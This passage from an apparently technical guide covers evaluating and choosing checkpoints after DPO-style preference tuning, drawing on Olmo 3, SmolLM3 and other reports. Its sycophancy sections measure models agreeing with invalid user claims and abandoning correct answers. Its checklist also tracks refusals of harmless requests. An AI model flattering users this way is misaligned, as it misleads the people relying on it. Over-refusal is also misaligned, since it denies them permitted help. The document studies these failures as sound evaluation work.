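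The same researchers ran a training experiment on instructions for AI judges. They picked 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophancy. For each value, they had Claude Opus write two sets of grading criteria, one emphasising the value and the other its opposite. The criteria emphasising supportiveness penalised responses that "challenge the user's position". They used each set to train a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with reinforcement learning.

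After 1,000 steps, the models trained to emphasise these values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases, compared with 36.9% for their opposites and 37.9% with neutral criteria. The gap between the values and their opposites had grown from 0.3 points at step 10 to 3 points, and inappropriate agreement was higher for each of the 20 values than for its opposite. With 20 values picked at random, it was higher for some and lower for others. Judge instructions can therefore cause some sycophancy, at least in this one small model. The experiment did not use DPO, but judges that label preference pairs work from similar instructions, so their instructions are worth checking for phrases that reward agreement.

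For DPO itself, the label-swapping experiment by Blank and colleagues is better evidence of cause. Auditing their text would have missed the problem, so only testing the tuned model can rule out such a problem.

Such a test needs valid claims as well as invalid ones, because otherwise a model that contradicts everyone would get a perfect score. It should also include users who don't want to be corrected. On SycoDrift, a set of 3,298 test messages, 14 models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages from such users and 14.0% of those from users open to criticism. If the product will give the model a user profile, the test should too. Placing a matching profile just before the message raised inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, by an average of seven points.

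### Factual accuracy on other kinds of question

Preference pairs that improve accuracy on one kind of question can fail to help with others. In *Beyond Under-Alignment*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2024) had two Llama models write several biographies each for many famous people, then checked the individual facts. They built about 2,750 preference pairs per model, with the more accurate biography as the chosen response, and trained on them with DPO and four similar algorithms.

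Nearly all the algorithms made Llama 3 8B's biographies more accurate. Accuracy on open-ended questions about other subjects barely improved, and scores fell on short factual questions and on questions with a false premise. A developer who tested only biographies would have missed these declines. The largest fall in the experiments was 8.47%.

The researchers attribute this to too little learning, because tuning changed less than a third as many word choices on the open-ended questions as on biographies. That may explain why accuracy hardly changed on the open-ended questions, but it doesn't explain the falls on two tests that this comparison did not cover.

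Yuan and colleagues split the biographies into single facts and repeatedly asked the model whether each one was true. When its answers contradicted each other, they paired a right answer with a wrong one. Adding 2,063 of these pairs raised scores by an average of 3.45% across the biography test and the other three. Both models are now old and the gain is modest, but the method suggests that pairs meant to improve accuracy should, as a precaution, include short answers and several kinds of question, not only long texts on one subject.

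### A checklist of side effects

Each row of the checklist needs its own score, compared with the SFT model's score on the same prompts. A developer should set the acceptable loss for each row before training.

| Side effect | What to run | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Padded responses | Average tokens per response by subject, with length-controlled AlpacaEval | Responses get longer but the adjusted score doesn't rise |
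| Compliance with harmful requests | Harmful part of WildJailbreak; StrongReject | Fewer refusals, even if the safety average is steady |
| Refusal of harmless requests | Harmless part of WildJailbreak; safe prompts in XSTest | Fewer answers |
| Social stereotypes | BBQ questions that the text doesn't settle | A higher bias score, even if accuracy is steady |
| Sycophancy | SycoDrift; objections to the model's correct answers | More agreement with invalid claims, or more abandoned correct answers |
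| Factual errors on unfamiliar kinds of question | Short factual questions and questions with a false premise | Lower accuracy than before tuning |
| Loss of skill in other subjects | MMLU, ARC-C, GSM8K and HumanEval+, each reported separately | A loss on any of them that a gain elsewhere offsets |

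## Choosing which checkpoint to keep

After a round of preference tuning, a developer usually has several checkpoints, trained at different learning rates or on different amounts of data, and can take only one or two to the next stage. In the best-documented open recipes, developers compare average scores, but they also look at response length, try the models by hand, and sometimes merge several checkpoints into one.

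### Olmo 3's selection rules

For Olmo 3 Instruct, Ettinger and colleagues narrowed the field in five steps:

1. They trained for one pass over the data at several learning rates, dataset sizes and limits on the length difference within a pair.
2. For each length limit, they kept the best-scoring checkpoint.
3. They picked the final DPO checkpoint by weighing scores against response length and by putting questions of their own to the models, which they call a "vibe test".
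4. They started reinforcement learning from two DPO checkpoints, one with the best average and one that scored slightly lower but did better in the vibe test.
5. They ranked the resulting checkpoints by average score and broke ties with benchmarks on which longer answers don't help. Another vibe test then looked for faults that the benchmarks had missed.

The tie-break matters because MATH and AIME scores rise with response length, so a wordy checkpoint can match a more concise one just by writing more. The rule doesn't define a tie. A sensible definition is any gap below the noise threshold, which is about 0.3 points for the average of 14 benchmarks run three times each.

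Time and compute limit how many checkpoints a developer can compare this way. For the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, SFT runs at four learning rates each took 36 hours on 256 processors. Evaluating, merging and confirming the checkpoints took about 12 more hours, because reasoning models write long answers to each test question.

### Why the best DPO checkpoint may not give the best final model

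When reinforcement learning starts from a DPO checkpoint, it can erase the differences that led to that checkpoint being chosen. Ettinger and colleagues ran 1,000 steps of RLVR on their 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, once from the SFT checkpoint and once from the DPO checkpoint. The table gives scores on five of the ten benchmarks and the mean of all ten.

| Benchmark | SFT | DPO | SFT, then RLVR | DPO, then RLVR |
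|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 77.9 | 75.9 | 82.8 | 82.3 |
| GPQA | 45.8 | 48.6 | 42.7 | 50.2 |
| AIME 2025 | 57.6 | 62.7 | 62.4 | 64.2 |
| LiveCodeBench | 67.8 | 75.1 | 70.7 | 73.4 |
| ZebraLogic | 57.9 | 60.6 | 63.1 | 62.9 |
| Mean of ten | 70.1 | 72.7 | 71.9 | 74.1 |

A developer with a strict minimum for IFEval would have mistakenly rejected the DPO checkpoint, which scored two points below the SFT model. After RLVR, the models trained from the two checkpoints were within half a point of each other on IFEval, and the one that started from DPO led by 2.2 points on average. The full training run brought the released model's IFEval score to 88.2.

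The 2.2-point lead comes from single runs, and a third of it comes from GPQA, the noisiest of the benchmarks measured for Olmo 3. Without GPQA, the lead is 1.6 points.

DPO's remaining advantage depended on what the later training targeted. On AlpacaEval, which reinforcement learning did not improve, the DPO model kept its lead. On OMEGA, a set of maths problems that the training targeted directly, both models scored about the same. On AIME 2025, the SFT model nearly caught up because the DPO model had little left to gain. These results suggest that abilities the next stage will not train should count for more when choosing a DPO checkpoint.

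Reinforcement learning raised the 32-billion-parameter Instruct model's AIME 2025 score from 23.3 to 57.9 and lowered its AlpacaEval score from 69.7 to 59.8. With later changes this large, a DPO checkpoint's lead of two or three points on either test could easily disappear.

There is less evidence that reinforcement learning can reverse the order of two DPO checkpoints. It comes mainly from the length-controlled version of Olmo 3 Instruct, which scored lower than its counterpart after DPO but higher after reinforcement learning. In the comparison above, the checkpoint that started ahead also finished ahead.

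A checkpoint's potential for further training may show up better in repeated attempts than in its ordinary score. The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ answers is right. Lambert, in *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, a 2026 lecture, gives the standard estimate. The developer samples $n$ answers per problem, counts the $c$ correct ones, and averages this quantity over all problems:

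$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \bigg/ \binom{n}{k}$$

Suppose one checkpoint always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. Its pass@1 and pass@8 are both 50%. Another solves each problem in 12 of 32 attempts. Its pass@1 is 37.5%, but its pass@8 is 98.8%. Reinforcement learning can reward a right answer only if the model sometimes produces one, so starting from the second checkpoint lets it reward right answers on more problems.

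Olmo 3's DPO model had a higher pass@k on AIME than the SFT model for $k$ up to 32, although its answers varied less. This is consistent with the DPO model also doing better after RLVR. Ranking several DPO checkpoints by pass@k is a reasonable extension, but one comparison with an SFT model does not show that it works.

### SmolLM3's approach

SmolLM3 is a 3-billion-parameter model that can answer with or without a chain of reasoning. Its developers ended training with anchored preference optimization (APO), a variant of DPO, so they were choosing a final model rather than a starting point for further training. The table draws on Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025) and *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025).

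| | Olmo 3 | SmolLM3 |
|---|---|---|
| Settings compared | Learning rate, dataset size, length limit | Learning rate, $\beta$, dataset size, loss function |
| Suite | Maths, reasoning, code, instructions, knowledge, chat and safety, plus tool use for Instruct | Maths, code, reasoning, instructions and several languages, with long-context tests after APO |
| Selection | Scores, response length and vibe tests | Scores in both reasoning modes |
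| Merging | Two SFT checkpoints of the reasoning model | All APO checkpoints, then an earlier checkpoint |
| Human testing | Vibe tests after SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning | Vibe tests of early SFT models |

An average score can hide differences between benchmarks and between reasoning modes. Without reasoning, SmolLM3 scored best at a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-6}$, but most of the advantage came from LiveCodeBench. With reasoning, rates above about $2 \times 10^{-6}$ made the model worse than it had been after SFT. The developers therefore chose $10^{-6}$, accepting a slightly lower score without reasoning to avoid that loss.

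Preference tuning raised SmolLM3's scores in most subjects, but the model did worse on RULER, which tests the use of very long inputs. Choosing a different APO checkpoint would not have solved this. SmolLM3's developers traced the loss mainly to an earlier stage of reasoning training, and their preference data, limited to 24,000 tokens per example, could do little to repair it. They averaged the APO checkpoints, then combined that average with an earlier checkpoint that was good at long inputs, giving the average nine times as much weight. This restored the base model's RULER score on inputs of up to 128,000 tokens.

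### Merging checkpoints instead of choosing one

Averaging the parameters of several checkpoints from one run can cancel some of the random variation between them. The benefit seems to depend on the learning rate. During pretraining, NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) repeatedly merged recent checkpoints over three different windows and took the best of the three merges. The best merge scored 2 to 4 points higher than the latest checkpoint while the learning rate was constant, but this advantage almost disappeared as the rate fell towards the end of training.

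*A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) reports a similar result. Its developers compared 22 merges from the last part of pretraining with the single checkpoint they had already selected. Some merges brought small gains but also small losses on the English averages, and none was clearly better. Both results are for base models. If they carry over to DPO, merging neighbouring checkpoints from the end of a run whose learning rate has already fallen will add little.

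Developers also merge checkpoints from different runs to combine their strengths. *PLaMo-100B* (2024), which describes a Japanese model, started with several DPO models trained on different data and with different settings. It merged two with distinct characters and reported that the result had the strengths of both "to some extent". Olmo 3's final SFT checkpoint for reasoning is likewise a weighted average of two models trained at different learning rates.

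A merged model may need further training. *Command A* (2025), a report from Cohere, describes merging as a coarse operation. A few SFT steps at a tenth to a twentieth of the normal learning rate brought many scores up to or above those of the specialist models in the merge. A later "polishing" stage recovered other lost performance and improved human preference most of all.

The number of possible merges also makes it easy to overfit the development suite. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a wide search over merges of 16 checkpoints, saved every 100 steps during post-training. In *If You Can't Use Them, Recycle Them* (2024), a search algorithm adjusted the weights of up to 16 SFT and preference-tuned checkpoints to raise benchmark scores, and merges of 8 or 16 beat merges of 2 or 4. More checkpoints allow better combinations, but they also give the search more ways to fit the questions in the suite.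 The winning merge therefore needs a test on questions the search did not use.

### Closed laboratories and research papers

Closed laboratories publish little about how they choose checkpoints. According to Lambert's lecture, they try to improve on about 50 prioritized evaluations, then publish results for a subset of public ones. They also still have people compare two models to judge qualities that benchmarks can't measure. Lambert worked on the open models Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, and outsiders can't confirm his figure of 50. He also points out that no laboratory discloses which public benchmarks it kept out of development, so readers can't tell which published scores are inflated by selection.

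Lambert cites an estimate that thoroughly running a modern suite of agentic tasks, in which the model uses tools over many steps, can cost more than $100,000. Even a well-funded lab will probably want to screen checkpoints on a smaller evaluation first.

Academic papers on preference tuning sometimes use far fewer tests. Yu and colleagues chose the datasets for *LIONs* on MT-Bench alone, and Pang and colleagues reported MixDPO's gains on three benchmarks that all use an LLM judge. Using so few tests is especially risky if researchers use the same scores to select the checkpoint and to support the paper's claim. Open Evals, Hugging Face's evaluation team, calls results "slightly biased" when they are reported on the benchmarks that guided development.

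The bias can favour a new method over its baseline. If a researcher reports the best AlpacaEval score among 20 equally good checkpoints of the new method, but has only one checkpoint of the baseline, the new method will appear about 2.3 points better on average through luck. Both methods should therefore get the same number of candidate checkpoints.

### What hands-on testing catches

SmolLM3's developers found a serious bug when they asked an early version of the model to talk like a pirate. They put the request in the system message, which holds standing instructions and comes before the conversation. The model ignored it because their software had deleted the custom instructions from every training example. Fixing the bug did not change the benchmark scores, so choosing a checkpoint by those scores could not have revealed it.

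Olmo 3's developers had a similar experience with reinforcement learning. They trained both Instruct sizes with response limits of 8,000 and 16,000 tokens, and the limit hardly changed the scores. In an internal demo, however, the smaller model behaved badly when trained with the higher limit, as did the larger model when trained with the lower one. The developers released the smaller model trained with the 8,000-token limit and the larger model trained with the 16,000-token limit.

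These tests are hard for others to repeat. The Olmo 3 account does not specify what the bad behaviour was, and the team describes one of its vibe tests as an internal benchmark. Testers who know which checkpoint they are using may also see what they expect. An overall impression leaves no record of how many responses were better, or by what standard.

Finding faults and comparing two checkpoints require different tests. A fault that affects a share $p$ of conversations will appear at least once in $n$ random conversations with probability $1-(1-p)^n$. If it affects 2% of conversations, 50 random conversations have a 64% chance of revealing it. But the SmolLM3 bug affected every conversation with custom instructions, so one such conversation was enough to expose it. When looking for faults, a wide range of prompts, including unusual ones, helps more than a large number of similar prompts.

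Once testers find a fault, they can often turn it into an automatic test. Hugging Face's developers had noticed in an earlier project that models trained on single questions failed to reason properly in longer conversations. For SmolLM3, they wrote a test that inserts tags at random turns to switch reasoning on or off and checks whether the model follows them. An early version of SmolLM3 failed to switch reasoning on after the first turn, and new training data fixed this.

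A comparison between two checkpoints would be more convincing if it were blind and used written criteria:

1. Before reading any responses, the testers write the prompts and the criteria, such as obeying the system message and answering the question before giving background.
2. Both checkpoints answer every prompt with the same settings. A program removes their names and shuffles the order.
3. At least two testers judge each pair separately on each criterion, then give an overall preference or a tie.
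4. The developer keeps the prompts, responses and votes, so that others can repeat or dispute the result.

A blind comparison of checkpoints needs more prompts than a typical informal session uses. If testers prefer one checkpoint in 30 of 50 decisions, excluding ties, a split at least that uneven would occur 20% of the time between equally good checkpoints. A test with an 80% chance of detecting a true 60% preference needs about 200 decisions without ties. Hiding the checkpoints' names doesn't remove length bias, so the developer should record response lengths alongside the votes.

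### A worked choice among three checkpoints

The checkpoints and scores in this example are invented. A developer has an SFT model and three DPO checkpoints, and has run every benchmark three times on each.

| Measure | SFT | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 68.0 | 69.1 | 69.0 | 69.2 |
| GPQA | 31.0 | 36.2 | 34.9 | 35.0 |
| MATH | 66.0 | 81.0 | 80.2 | 77.9 |
| HumanEval+ | 70.0 | 75.4 | 74.5 | 74.3 |
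| IFEval | 82.0 | 81.3 | 81.2 | 83.4 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 24.0 | 48.2 | 45.8 | 44.2 |
| Mean of the six | 56.8 | 65.2 | 64.3 | 64.0 |
| Harmful requests refused (%) | 84 | 66 | 82 | 81 |
| Average tokens per response | 310 | 720 | 640 | 410 |

The developer set the rules before seeing these results. Compared with the SFT model, a checkpoint may lose at most 3 points on any benchmark and 5 points on refusals. Among the checkpoints within these limits, the developer keeps the one with the highest mean score unless the gap is within the noise. In that case, the developer uses IFEval and MMLU to break the tie, because they expect longer answers to raise those scores least.

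Checkpoint A has the best mean score but fails the safety minimum, because it refuses harmful requests 18 percentage points less often than the SFT model. Chance can't explain a drop that large on a test with 2,000 prompts, like the harmful part of WildJailbreak. Another training run with different safety pairs might fix this. Checkpoints B and C pass every minimum.

Two checkpoints' means over these six benchmarks must differ by about 0.6 points to be distinguished from noise, assuming the noise measured for Olmo 3, independent errors and three runs per checkpoint. B leads C by only 0.3 points, so they are tied.

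**Tie-break.** The MMLU scores differ by 0.2, which is also within the noise. C leads by 2.2 points on IFEval, more than the threshold of 1.4, so C wins. B leads by 2.3 points on MATH, which is also too large a difference to be noise, but its responses are over 50% longer than C's. A developer building a maths tutor might reasonably have written a rule that favoured B.

As a final check, the developer runs a blind comparison, in which testers prefer C in 96 of 160 decisions. If the checkpoints were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 1.4% of the time. The developer keeps C and then runs the unseen suite on it, because the scores in the table helped to select C.

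If the developer plans to do reinforcement learning on maths and instruction following next, the choice is less certain, because that training could close the gaps on both MATH and IFEval. If there is enough compute for two runs, the developer should train from both B and C and apply the same rules to the results.
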